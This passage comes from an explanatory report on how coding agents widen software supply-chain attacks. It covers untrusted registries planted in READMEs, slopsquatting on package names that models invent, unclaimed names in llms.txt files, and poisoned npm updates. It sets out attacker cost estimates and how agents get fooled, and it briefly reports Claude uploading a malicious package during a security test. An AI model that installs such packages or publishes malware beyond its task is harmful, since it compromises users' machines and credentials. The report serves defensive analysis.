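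Asking an agent to set up a freshly copied project is normal, and additional registries are common. Bagmar and Saraf found the option for adding one in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. After excluding well-known registries such as PyTorch's, they estimated that one to a few thousand projects per programming language used an unfamiliar one. Most of those are presumably legitimate, so an agent that refused every unfamiliar registry would often block legitimate work.

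In other respects the tests were less typical. Each project was small and contained a planted problem, whereas most real projects contain no attack, so the failure rates apply only once an agent has encountered an attack. The tests also had no user present, whereas most developers in Stack Overflow's survey said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. A user who approves each command might notice a strange web address in it, but would not see one in a dependency list, because the command shows only the list's file name.

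Bagmar and Saraf found that many agents install from untrusted sources. They didn't test people on the same projects, so their results don't show that developers would have been more careful.

### What attackers are doing

Crude typosquatting was declining before coding agents became common. According to ISACA's *The 2025 Software Supply Chain Security Report*, the security company ReversingLabs found over 70% fewer simple typosquats in 2024 than in 2023. ReversingLabs researchers thought stricter registry policies explained much of the overall drop in malicious packages.

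Many attackers now use believable names instead of misspelled ones. Sonatype's *Beyond Typosquatting Attacks* analysed 4,309 malicious packages and found that 91% of those imitating a trusted name did more than misspell it. Their names suggested plugins, settings or development kits for well-known software. Sonatype released the study alongside an expansion of a product it sells to block malicious packages.

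Yet OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) reports that most malicious packages discovered from January to mid-May 2026 still relied on typosquatting or dependency confusion rather than hijacking genuine packages. Veracode's *Spring 2026 Threat Research* (2026) reports that typosquatting is rising. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions, since OpenSourceMalware counts any name similar to a legitimate one as a typosquat, including many that Sonatype would categorize separately.

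A campaign on 28 May 2026 shows how blurred the categories are. Within a few hours, one new account published 14 packages that stole credentials for cloud services. Microsoft (2026) called the packages typosquats, but according to Techzine's *Microsoft discovers new npm attack in 14 packages*, they posed as tools for the search programs OpenSearch and Elasticsearch.

Believable names should work better on agents than crude misspellings, as azurecore did. But they also work on people and are harder for registries to block, so attackers had reason to adopt them even without agents.

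PromptMink is better evidence that attackers have agents in mind. Its operators published bait packages for cryptocurrency software. The bait packages contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that did. When npm removed a malicious package, the operators replaced it and kept the bait, along with whatever reputation the bait had built. Pezo counted 60 packages over seven months and linked them to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group. In February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added one of the bait packages to a cryptocurrency trading program.

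Pezo suspects that the operators wrote the boastful READMEs for coding agents, and argues that the packages fooled agents more successfully than they fooled people. The article gives only two examples of agents using the packages, too few to support that comparison. The operators also still relied partly on names, since some of the malicious packages imitated popular ones.

Attackers do deliver malicious packages through project files. In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Rizzo found more than 50 malicious packages, including some from PromptMink, in over 100 GitHub projects aimed at cryptocurrency developers. Anyone who follows a project's setup instructions installs the malicious package, even without mistyping a name. This resembles Bagmar and Saraf's tests, except that the packages came from npm instead of a registry the attackers ran.

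There is no good evidence yet that attackers have moved to their own registries on a large scale. But the companies that count malicious packages mostly watch public registries such as npm and PyPI, so they could easily miss a package that exists only on an attacker's server and reaches victims through a line in a README.

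## Package names that models invent or nobody owns

A coding agent can try to install the wrong package even if nobody has tampered with the project, because its language model sometimes makes up the name. The installation then fails, unless an attacker has already registered that name. Registering such names is called slopsquatting, from "slop", slang for careless AI output.

### Why models invent names

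A language model writes a package name by predicting likely text, without first looking up whether the package exists. Package names follow conventions, such as putting a toolkit's name before a word for the task, so a model can easily invent one that sounds right. One example is react-codeshift, which Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, explains as a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that rewrite code automatically.

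Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. The first is that companies train their models on many of the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name or by the name programs use to load it. For example, Python programs load the image-processing package OpenCV as cv2, but its name on PyPI is opencv-python. The second is that models apply naming patterns too widely. A JavaScript program can load @ember/service, which looks like a separate package but comes only as part of the Ember toolkit's main package.

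An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if models invent it again. The attacker can find candidate names without special access to the models, by asking them many programming questions and noting which suggested packages don't exist. The attacker then publishes malicious packages under some of those names. The attack succeeds when someone later asks a similar question, the model suggests the same name, and the user or agent installs the package.

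### How often models invent names

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al.) provides a baseline from 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were never produced by more than one model.

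In April 2026, Churilov asked five newer models questions from the same collection and gathered 199,840 answers. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Half of all the questions asked for Python code and half for JavaScript.

For a revised analysis in November 2026, Churilov checked doubtful names against the live registries in two ways and repeated both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counted as invented if it didn't exist when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered it afterwards. Names such as cv2 didn't count if they appeared only in code that loads a package, because that code is correct.

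| Model | Invented share of all packages named | In Python | In JavaScript | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The best of these models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo, the best in the 2024 study, which invented package names at a rate of 3.59%. The improvement is among open models. In the 2024 study, they invented names about four times as often as commercial models, but the open model DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini. Churilov didn't test the small open models that people run on their own computers, which may still be much worse.

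GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it named than any other model did, but it had the smallest share of answers with an invented name, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

The rates also depend on what people ask. Across the five models, 2.3% and 3.1% of packages were invented in answers to the two sets of Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.8% and 5.4% for the two sets written by a language model. Both kinds of question may differ from what people ask of coding agents. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have trained on them, which would make the measured rates too low.

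### Which names are worth registering

The five models invented 2,282 different names between them, and all five came up with the same 104, of which 88 were for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These 104 names were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the other names.

If people asked these models a million similar questions, a typical name from the 104 would come up about 130 times, and a typical name from the rest about eight times. At $10 per machine, an attacker needs 116 machines to recover the estimated $1,160 cost of the search. A typical name from the 104 would slightly exceed that number if every mention led to an installation and nothing blocked the code. The real yield would be lower, because many mentions are lines of code that load a package rather than commands that install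 it.

But an attacker can register many names and may not need such an expensive search. The $1,160 covers queries to all five models, and those to DeepSeek cost $11.11.

The concentration on a few names also helps defenders. If the registries had reserved all 104 names, 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's sample would have been useless to attackers. The registries would have to repeat the search because new models will invent other names, but each search would cost them no more than it costs an attacker.

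Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new package before it goes online, but both refuse some names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier, longer list of invented names, the team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them. On npm, outsiders could register 12 of the 16 names in the current set, according to Socket's review. The other four begin with @ember/, a prefix that belongs to the Ember organisation.

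Registries could block more names by refusing lookalikes of existing packages. Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a registered package's name by one character. But npm has about 4.2 million packages, so a rule that protected all of them would also stop many honest developers from using the names they want.

Researchers can also have trouble reporting invented names. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports. npm's support site sent such reports to a bug bounty programme, which Churilov considered unsuitable for academic work.

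### An accidental experiment

Churilov sent the list to PyPI and Socket in confidence on 29 April 2026, then published it by mistake in a public code repository the next day. It stayed there until 7 November. Churilov then used the mistake to test whether attackers register invented names sooner when somebody publishes them.

The main test compared names on the published list with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. It matched the two groups by how often the names came up and how long they were. None of the 87 published names had been registered, while two of the 101 unpublished ones had been. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5.

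This is weak evidence about what a widely publicised list would do. The archive containing the list had only 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. The groups were also so small that, by Churilov's calculation, the test could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised the share of registered names from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

Overall, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, about 1%, within about six months. The rate was almost the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). The unpublished names that people registered had typically stayed available for another three months after the list went online, so attackers don't seem to have been racing to claim them.

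Churilov didn't inspect 22 of the 25 packages. Of the other three, one had contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. The number of malicious packages could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 23.

### Why so cheap an attack seems rare

Registering a name is free, so 1% in six months is very little, probably because attackers gain little from it, and slowly. A typical name from the 104 appears in about one in 7,700 answers, and a slopsquatter has to keep the package online while waiting for installations. An attacker who already has working malware can also deliver it in other ways. In Bagmar and Saraf's runs, an untrusted registry in a README fooled agents two-thirds of the time, although an attacker using that method first has to get people to use the project.

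But the 1% figure understates the attack, because it covers only names that were still unregistered in April 2026. If an attacker had registered a name in 2025, Churilov's method would have treated it as an existing package and excluded it. Attackers may have registered the most promising names first.

There is some evidence of this. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting. That seems doubtful for the 13 on npm, because npm replaced the malware with placeholders, and Socket did not consider names with these placeholders exploitable. The earlier malware also doesn't prove that the attackers were slopsquatting. They may have picked plausible names without consulting a model, and the models may have learned some of the names from reports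 about the malware.

Counts of malicious packages don't show how often attackers register names that models invent. In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a campaign that had published more than 700 packages within 48 hours, under names such as checkout-mobile-bnpl. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 packages in the same campaign and found them spread across many automatically created accounts. If the names came from models' answers, the campaign registered over 30 times as many as Churilov found. But OpenSourceMalware says only that the names appear to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated, and a model is unlikely to send anyone to a random name.

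Some packages in malware databases also come from researchers who publish test packages to demonstrate a security flaw and earn a bug bounty, a reward that companies pay for reporting flaws. OpenSourceMalware reports that such researchers accounted for 25 to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025. It also describes an invented package name that somebody did exploit, Events Channel. The package was still on npm with 168,000 downloads after it had been reported, though a download count doesn't show how many victims there were.

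### When an agent can look the name up

The models Churilov tested had to answer without looking anything up. A coding agent can run the install command, see the error if the package doesn't exist, and search for the right name. The security company TrendAI reports that agents with such tools can catch invented names that a model alone would miss. But they don't catch all of them, and Park found in *Slopsquatting* that even leading coding agents sometimes invent a package.

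However, the installation error protects agents only from unregistered names, which are harmless anyway. Once an attacker registers a name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error that would prompt it to correct the name.

Retrying can even increase the risk. Suppose each guess has probability g of being a genuine package and probability a of being the attacker's, and otherwise doesn't exist. An agent that tries once installs the attacker's package with probability a. If the agent keeps guessing until something installs, the probability becomes

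a ÷ (a + g)

Retrying makes almost no difference for a routine task, with g = 95% and a = 0.1%, but it raises the probability from 5% to 33% for an obscure task, with g = 10% and a = 5%. This assumes each guess is independent. An agent that searches the web between attempts, or gives up, should do better.

Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested retries on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They gave it 300 Python requests, 105 of them designed to provoke mistakes. Their program rejected the first answer in 114 cases, and a retry fixed 28 of these. The program then passed 85 of the remaining requests to a larger Llama model, which fixed only 14, a failure rate of about 84%. Raj and Sahu therefore recommend using a model from a different family as the backup.

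Raj and Sahu also found that checking whether a package exists isn't enough. Their program flagged packages as invented or suspicious 179 times, and in about half of these cases the name was already on PyPI. They describe these packages as squats or poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. But 36 of the roughly 90 cases involved the name pil. Python programs import the Pillow package under the name PIL, so some of those 36 may have been false alarms.

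The program judged existing packages mainly by how many maintainers they had and whether they linked to a GitHub project. Attackers can fake the link, as they did for the malicious packages that borrowed other projects' stars.

A dedicated lookup tool may do better. Rubino's *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting* tested ten models on 30 package names that models were already known to invent. Depending on the model, they accepted 0% to 87% of the names without help and 0% to 3% with a lookup tool called DepScope. The test appeared on DepScope's own website, and names that researchers already know about are presumably the easiest to catch.

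Model developers can also use registries to tell real names from invented ones and train models to stop inventing them, as Spracklen and others have done. They acknowledge that an attacker could defeat this by registering an invented name before the training, because the model would then learn to treat the name as real.

### Invented names that spread through skills

An invented package name becomes more useful to an attacker once somebody writes it into a document, because every agent that follows the document will request that package, whether or not a model invents the name again.

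This happened with react-codeshift. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, traced the name to one change to a public GitHub project on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of them included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a program that runs npm packages and downloads them first if necessary.

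Other people then copied the skills, apparently without checking whether the package existed. By January 2026 the package name was in 237 GitHub repositories (project folders), none of them prominent. About 100 were direct copies of the original project, one user had put the skill into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese.

Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package because automated scanners and copies of the registry fetch it. Downloads of an unused package then usually stop, but react-codeshift had another 12 over the next five days. Eriksen concludes that these came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but downloads by people who copied the command would look the same.

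If twelve downloads in five days each came from a different machine worth $10, an attacker would earn about $24 a day. At that rate, it would take 48 days to reach 116 machines and recover the cost of a $1,160 search. But this attacker could skip that search, since Eriksen found the name by searching GitHub for npx commands and checking which packages didn't exist.

An invented name can get far more traffic when a well-known company's instructions include it. The researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under huggingface-cli, another name that models had invented. It drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the name appeared in a README from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to Aikido.

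### Unowned names in official documentation

People also write instructions for packages that don't exist. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following an instruction in the documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, to run mikro-orm-esm with npx. No package on npm had that name, so anyone could have registered it.

A mistake like this can easily go unnoticed. A package can install a command whose name differs from its own. The command works for people who already have the package, including whoever wrote the instructions. On a machine without the package, npx looks in the registry for a package with the command's name, and that name may be unclaimed or belong to an attacker.

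Some companies now publish documentation for AI, such as llms.txt files, which summarise a website for language models and list its most important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found 584,107 of these files, two-thirds of them produced by a plugin.

Security researcher Alon Hertz examined llms.txt files from 6,214 company websites, including those of defence contractors and large technology companies. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, 120 of the sites, or about 2%, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Possible causes include typing errors, renamed packages and text invented by a language model, so not all of these names are evidence of hallucination.

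*AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* (三村, 2026) counts more than 237 package names and domains that anyone could claim. Hertz registered some of the package names and published harmless code under them that sent a report when it ran. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as the network of a Fortune 500 company. A report from a second Fortune 500 company followed within an hour, and TechRadar mentions a few dozen more after that.

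The first report came after only four minutes, so it may have come from a security scanner rather than an agent. Some scanners run new packages to see what they do. Sophos described an incident in which Claude, during a security test, uploaded a malicious package under an unregistered name from a document. The package reached 15 real systems in about an hour, including a security company's scanner.

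Hertz's direct tests of agents are therefore better evidence. They covered five setups of leading models and two command-line agents. In some cases, an agent given only a vendor's name found the official documentation and installed the package mentioned there, although the vendor had never registered the package's name.

Most llms.txt files would give an attacker few chances. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that 28% of the websites it studied had one and that 97% of the files were never read. An attacker would have to find an unregistered package name in one of the few files that agents read, or in documentation that people also use.

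At least one attacker has already used such a name. While examining the files, Hertz found that documentation for Clerk, a service that handles user logins, could lead agents to a malicious npm package. Someone had registered the name of one of Clerk's commands and published code under it that sent information about the user's machine to an outside server. 三村 reports that Clerk has since corrected the instructions to name its own package, @clerk/eslint-plugin.

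## Many agents making the same choice

Slopsquatting works only when a model gets a package's name wrong, but poisoning works even when everyone picks the right package. The attacker doesn't need to influence anyone's choice, though the attack pays better if many people and agents have already chosen the same package.

### How alike the picks are

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight language models 525 Python tasks that didn't name the packages to use. The three packages that every model used most were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib, which handle calculations, tables and charts. Each model used only 32 to 39 different packages across all the tasks. Each model also wrote the first code for a database project 100 times, and used the package SQLAlchemy at least 99 times.

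The tasks explain some of this uniformity. Their reference solutions used only 34 packages, so the models' range of 32 to 39 is about what one would expect. The frequency of each package is more informative. The reference solutions used NumPy in 220 tasks, and seven of the eight models used it in more, up to 371. But the reference solutions used pandas in 232 tasks, and the models used it in 210 to 259. So the models clearly favoured NumPy more than the reference solutions did, but not pandas. Part of the NumPy gap comes from the method, because each model had three attempts at a task and a package counted if it appeared in any of them.

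Those models are now old, and they worked without a project or tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested the agent Claude Code with three models inside four newly started projects. They asked questions such as "i need a database, what should i use" and collected 2,430 responses. Within the same programming language, the three models had the same top pick in 18 of 20 categories. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated builds, took 94% of the picks in its category, and the interface toolkit shadcn/ui took 90% in its own.

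The project affected Claude Code's picks more than the wording of the question did. Claude Code recommended the hosting service Vercel for every JavaScript project and a rival, Railway, for most Python ones. All three models came from Anthropic, so their agreement doesn't show that Codex or Gemini would make the same picks. Many of the picks were services rather than packages, and Claude extracted them from its own responses.

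Agents don't always favour established packages. In 88 responses, Redux, a well-known JavaScript package for managing an application's data, was never the first choice, while its rival Zustand was the first choice in 57. If this is typical, agents could quickly make a package a valuable target before its maintainers have had reason to protect their accounts as a major project would.

### The same agent on the same task

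A later experiment found far less agreement. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist 50 tasks in each of four programming languages. They compared the agents' lists of dependencies by dividing the number of packages on both lists by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

J is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. For JavaScript tasks, the pair of Codex and Gemini averaged 0.07. Python lists were the most alike, but every pair of agents still averaged below 0.5.

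Claude Code's package choices also varied between runs of the same task. Vangala and Malik ran it three times on each task, starting a new conversation each time, and the three lists of packages never matched completely. In Python, the three lists together contained an average of 5.5 different packages per task, of which an average of only 0.2 appeared in all three.

The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the near-unanimous choice of SQLAlchemy. Many of the tasks here, such as analysing a spreadsheet file, hardly need a package. On tasks that the language's built-in tools could handle, Claude still added outside packages 91.8% of the time. Agents may agree on the obvious package for a big job but differ on optional ones. The instructions also asked for indirect dependencies, so two lists could differ only because one was more complete.

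A package can also be a popular target even when agreement on each task is low. If an agent uses a package in 20% of its tasks, but in a different 20% on each run, repeated runs will disagree and the package will still be on many machines. Different packages can also share the same indirect dependencies. In Vangala and Malik's JavaScript projects, the installer ended up with an average of 11.4 times as many packages as the agent had listed, so much of the possible overlap is in indirect dependencies.

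### Writing code instead of adding a package

An agent that writes its own code instead of using an existing product isn't exposed if an attacker poisons that product. In Ong and Vikati's study, custom code accounted for 252 of the 2,073 picks they could identify, more than any single product. Claude Code wrote its own login system every time in the Python project, but these systems still used smaller packages such as passlib and python-jose.

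*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) built 60 tasks around popular packages without naming them. One task, for example, called for a script for heavy numerical calculations, which would suit NumPy. Claude Opus 5.5 declared no dependency in 34 of 180 runs. On the npm tasks, it declared the expected package in only 9 of 30 runs. Vangala and Malik's agents may have added packages more readily because their instructions asked for a file listing them.

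Agents rarely add new dependencies to established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to projects with more than 100 stars. In 29.5% of them, the agent added a line that loads a library, either built into the language or from an outside package. Only 1.3% of all the changes added a new dependency.

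The agents loaded 3,988 different outside packages. Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow range that models choose when working without a project. But the changes came from 1,832 projects, whose developers had probably chosen many of those packages already. Some packages were still clear favourites, such as the testing package pytest, which appeared in 812 (42%) of the 1,914 Python changes that loaded an outside package.

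The 1.3% figure may be much too low. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of changes and found that agents made 53,277 dependency changes. About 45% of these, or roughly 24,000, were additions, compared with Twist and Zhang's 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more programming languages, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

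The average also depends heavily on a few projects. Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, analysed what appears to be the same collection and found that 13 projects accounted for 42.5% of the changes. Over a third of Twist and Zhang's changes were in the language Go, where agents almost never added dependencies. Without Go, the share of changes that added dependencies rises to 2.0%.

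Agents therefore probably influence the choice of packages most when a project is new. After that, both people and agents tend to keep the packages already there, so an early choice can expose a project to poisoning for years.

### Two kinds of monoculture

A software monoculture exists when many machines run the same code, so that one flaw or poisoned update can affect them all. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region planted with one crop. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) traces the argument to a 2003 paper on operating systems by Geer and colleagues. Later researchers applied it to artificial intelligence. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decisions depend on the same model, so they can go wrong together.

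An algorithmic monoculture can create a software monoculture if the shared model keeps recommending the same package. But people created software monocultures long before language models existed. The packages that an attacker poisoned in September 2025 already had more than two billion weekly downloads combined.

The weakness of using a second agent to check the first, mentioned earlier, can be written as a formula. Ghanem adapts it from one that Eckhardt and Lee developed for programs written by separate teams. Let b be the chance that the first agent makes a mistake in a given situation and t the chance that the checker misses it. Across all situations, the share of mistakes that get through is

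P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average, and the covariance Cov(b, t) is positive if the checker tends to fail in the same situations as the first agent. For example, suppose neither agent ever fails on half of all package choices, and each fails 20% of the time on the other half. Each agent fails 10% of the time overall, so if their failures were unrelated, a mistake would get through in 1% of cases. Instead, a mistake gets through in half of 20% × 20%, or 2%, of cases.

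People's mistakes overlap too. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The mistakes of agents that share training data probably overlap more. Poisoned packages should be a particularly bad case, because the models were trained before the attack. Every model may classify the package as trustworthy, so checking with a second one won't reveal that someone stole the maintainer's account yesterday.

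Ghanem's remedy is a different kind of check, such as a program that applies fixed rules. For example, a program that compares each version with a list of known malware doesn't rely on a model to assess the package, but it can't detect a malicious version that nobody has reported yet.

### Why concentration makes an account worth stealing

In the earlier case, agents making identical choices didn't raise an attacker's average profit unless the attacker could test a package before publishing it. Poisoning is different because the attacker can see which package is popular before choosing a target.

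Suppose ten packages do the same job, and 20,000 machines install or update to the newest version of one of them while a malicious version is online. Each compromised machine is worth $10. If the ten packages are equally popular, poisoning one of them brings in $20,000. If 90% of the machines use the same package, poisoning that one brings in $180,000. An account that costs $50,000 to steal is worth stealing only in the second case.

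The other nine packages become worse targets because they share the remaining 10%, so the users they still have are safer than before. The popular package may also have better-protected accounts and more people watching for trouble. Concentration therefore increases the attacker's profit only if the cost of breaking in and the risk of early detection rise more slowly than the number of users.

It is still unclear how much agents add to the existing concentration. To find out, researchers would have to give developers and current agents the same projects and compare how often each group's code uses each package, including through indirect dependencies. The comparison with reference solutions in Twist and colleagues' study comes closest, and it gave mixed results.

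### Poisoned packages in 2026

The September 2025 attacker reached an enormous number of downloads but made almost nothing, because the malware targeted cryptocurrency. Several attacks in 2026 targeted credentials instead, which attackers can sell or use to break into other systems.

On 4 August 2026, an attacker put malware into keyv, a package for storing data, and eight related npm packages. According to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attacker had broken into the maintainer's GitHub account. Underhill's *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported the same day that credential-stealing malware had spread to hundreds of packages. The next day, TechRadar ran the headline *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

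The counts probably differ because the malware was a worm, which could spread by itself. If it steals a developer's publishing credentials, it can poison that developer's packages too. After the attacker carries out the first break-in, each new victim who maintains packages can lead to more victims with almost no extra effort. A developer's machine is therefore worth more to the attacker than the login data on it. The same family of malware was still spreading on 28 August, when Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another established package.

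Attackers can also compromise packages from large companies. *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June that attackers had put malware into 32 packages published under the software company Red Hat's official npm prefix. The malware stole credentials for cloud services and build systems. The prefix did belong to Red Hat, so checking it would not have revealed the malware.

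*From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach* (Trent, 2026) summarises the security company Qualys's analysis of another attack, in which malware got into 639 versions of 323 packages in the @antv family, which includes charting tools. One of the packages, echarts-for-react, had over a million downloads a week. The malware stole credentials during installation, and cancelling the installation didn't help once the malicious script had run.

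These counts of packages and versions don't measure how many machines the malware infected. That depends on how long each malicious version was online and how many installers selected it. A million downloads a week is about 6,000 an hour, so a single package can give an attacker many chances to infect a machine in just one hour. But many of those downloads may be of older versions, and some come from machines that hold nothing worth stealing.

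The keyv attack began with a stolen account, so the attacker didn't need to fool a coding agent. Agents may have installed the malicious versions, but we can't infer how often from the number of poisoned packages. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed a North Korean group for the surge in such attacks and that generative AI is changing what malicious packages look like. That change comes from attackers using AI to make malware, which they could do even if no developer used an agent.

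### What agents add to automated builds

Many software projects have a build system that installs the dependencies on a clean machine and runs tests whenever somebody proposes a change. No person or agent chooses the packages again. If the project has a lock file, which records the exact version of every dependency, the build normally installs those versions rather than a new malicious one. Without a lock file, it may install the newest version the project allows, so build systems were already spreading poisoned updates quickly before coding agents existed.

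An agent is more exposed when it adds a package for the first time, because an install command without a specified version installs the latest release. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, whenever Opus 5.5 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash added the expected npm or PyPI package, the dependency declaration allowed the newest version.

For a rough comparison, suppose a package with 6,000 downloads an hour has a malicious newest version online for one hour. Agents adding the package to a project make 1% of the downloads and always get the newest version. Of the remaining downloads, mostly by automated builds, 10% are of that version. Agents then make 60 malicious downloads and everything else makes 594, so agents account for about 9% of the total. If agents made 10% of all downloads instead, their share of the malicious ones would rise to about 53%. The 1% and 10% figures are guesses, and nobody seems to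 have published the real numbers.

Agents also cause more automated builds. They propose millions of changes every month, and many projects run a build for each proposed change. Developers would have made some of those changes themselves, so not all of these builds are additional. But the additional builds can still give a poisoner more installs, even if the agents never choose a package.

### Known flaws and fresh malware

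An agent can avoid a new poisoned version of a package by accident if it uses an old version number it remembers from its training data. But the old version may have a vulnerability that attackers already know about.

Singla and colleagues checked 37,574 package versions that agents had added or updated and 40,110 that people had. As mentioned earlier, 2.46% of the agents' choices and 1.64% of the people's had known vulnerabilities. A fixed version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Switching to the fixed version would have required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the people's.

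Across all their changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This doesn't prove that agents have worse judgement, because the agents and people may have been doing different jobs. A developer who sets out to install security fixes, for example, will improve the human total.

YUL, a program by Sharma and colleagues, checks each dependency that an agent declares and blocks it if it is stale, meaning that the declaration rules out the latest release. Without YUL, Opus 5.5 declared a stale dependency in 29% of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%.

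| Where the dependency came from | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven, for Java | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo, for Rust | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

GitHub Actions lets developers reuse build steps written by other people. It has no install command that looks up the latest version, so the agents wrote version numbers from memory. Excluding the GitHub Actions tasks, the share of stale dependencies falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. A stale dependency isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose an older version because the newest wouldn't work with the rest of the project.

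The results for GitHub Actions combine both risks. The agents wrote labels such as v4 when the latest release was 7.0.1, so the project misses everything in versions 5 to 7. The maintainer can point the v4 label at different code within the same major version. An attacker who steals the maintainer's account could therefore point it at malicious code.

On npm and PyPI, the agents avoided old flaws by keeping up with new releases, but this also makes them more likely to install a newly poisoned one. A poisoned release is the more serious risk, because an attacker still has to find a way to exploit an old flaw.

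Suppose attackers poison a package once a year and the malicious version stays online for three hours. An agent that installs the newest version at a random time has a 3 in 8,760 chance of getting it, or about 0.034%. If older versions have a known flaw 2.46% of the time, installing one is equally risky when attackers exploit about one in 72 of those flaws and do as much damage as the poisoned version would.

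Most packages are surely poisoned less than once a year, which favours installing the newest version, but the packages that agents and build systems use most are more likely to be exceptions. An agent could also take a middle course and install a recent version that fixes the known flaws but has been out long enough for someone to have noticed any malware.

### Downloads that nobody chose

Automated installs also make it harder to tell which packages people and agents prefer. During the burst described earlier, Codex downloads peaked at 130.5 million in a week, compared with about 6 million in a normal week. Amplifying suggests that another package or a build step may have been fetching Codex automatically. A single popular build step could add millions of downloads without anyone deciding to use the product.

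The burst can keep an average high after it ends. One week with 130.5 million downloads and three with 6 million each give a four-week average of about 37 million, six times the normal level. Somebody looking at a monthly figure could mistake this for a sudden rise in popularity.

Download counts can also fall while use grows. Claude Code's weekly npm downloads dropped from about 13 million to 8 million in late April 2026, after Anthropic began recommending other ways to install it.

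These examples concern downloads of the agents' own programs. Agents probably inflate the download counts of other packages too, because an agent that starts each task on a clean machine may download the same dependencies every time. One developer who runs 50 such tasks could look like 50 users. Registries can't easily correct for this, since an agent usually runs the same installer a person would.

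A registry that ranks packages by downloads could create a feedback loop in which agents' installs move a package up the list and make other agents more likely to choose it. Attackers can use the same public counts to choose a package to poison, but the counts are a poor guide to how many separate machines are worth attacking. A temporary build machine might hold no useful data, or it might hold credentials for a company's entire cloud account.

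### Whether uniformity helps defenders

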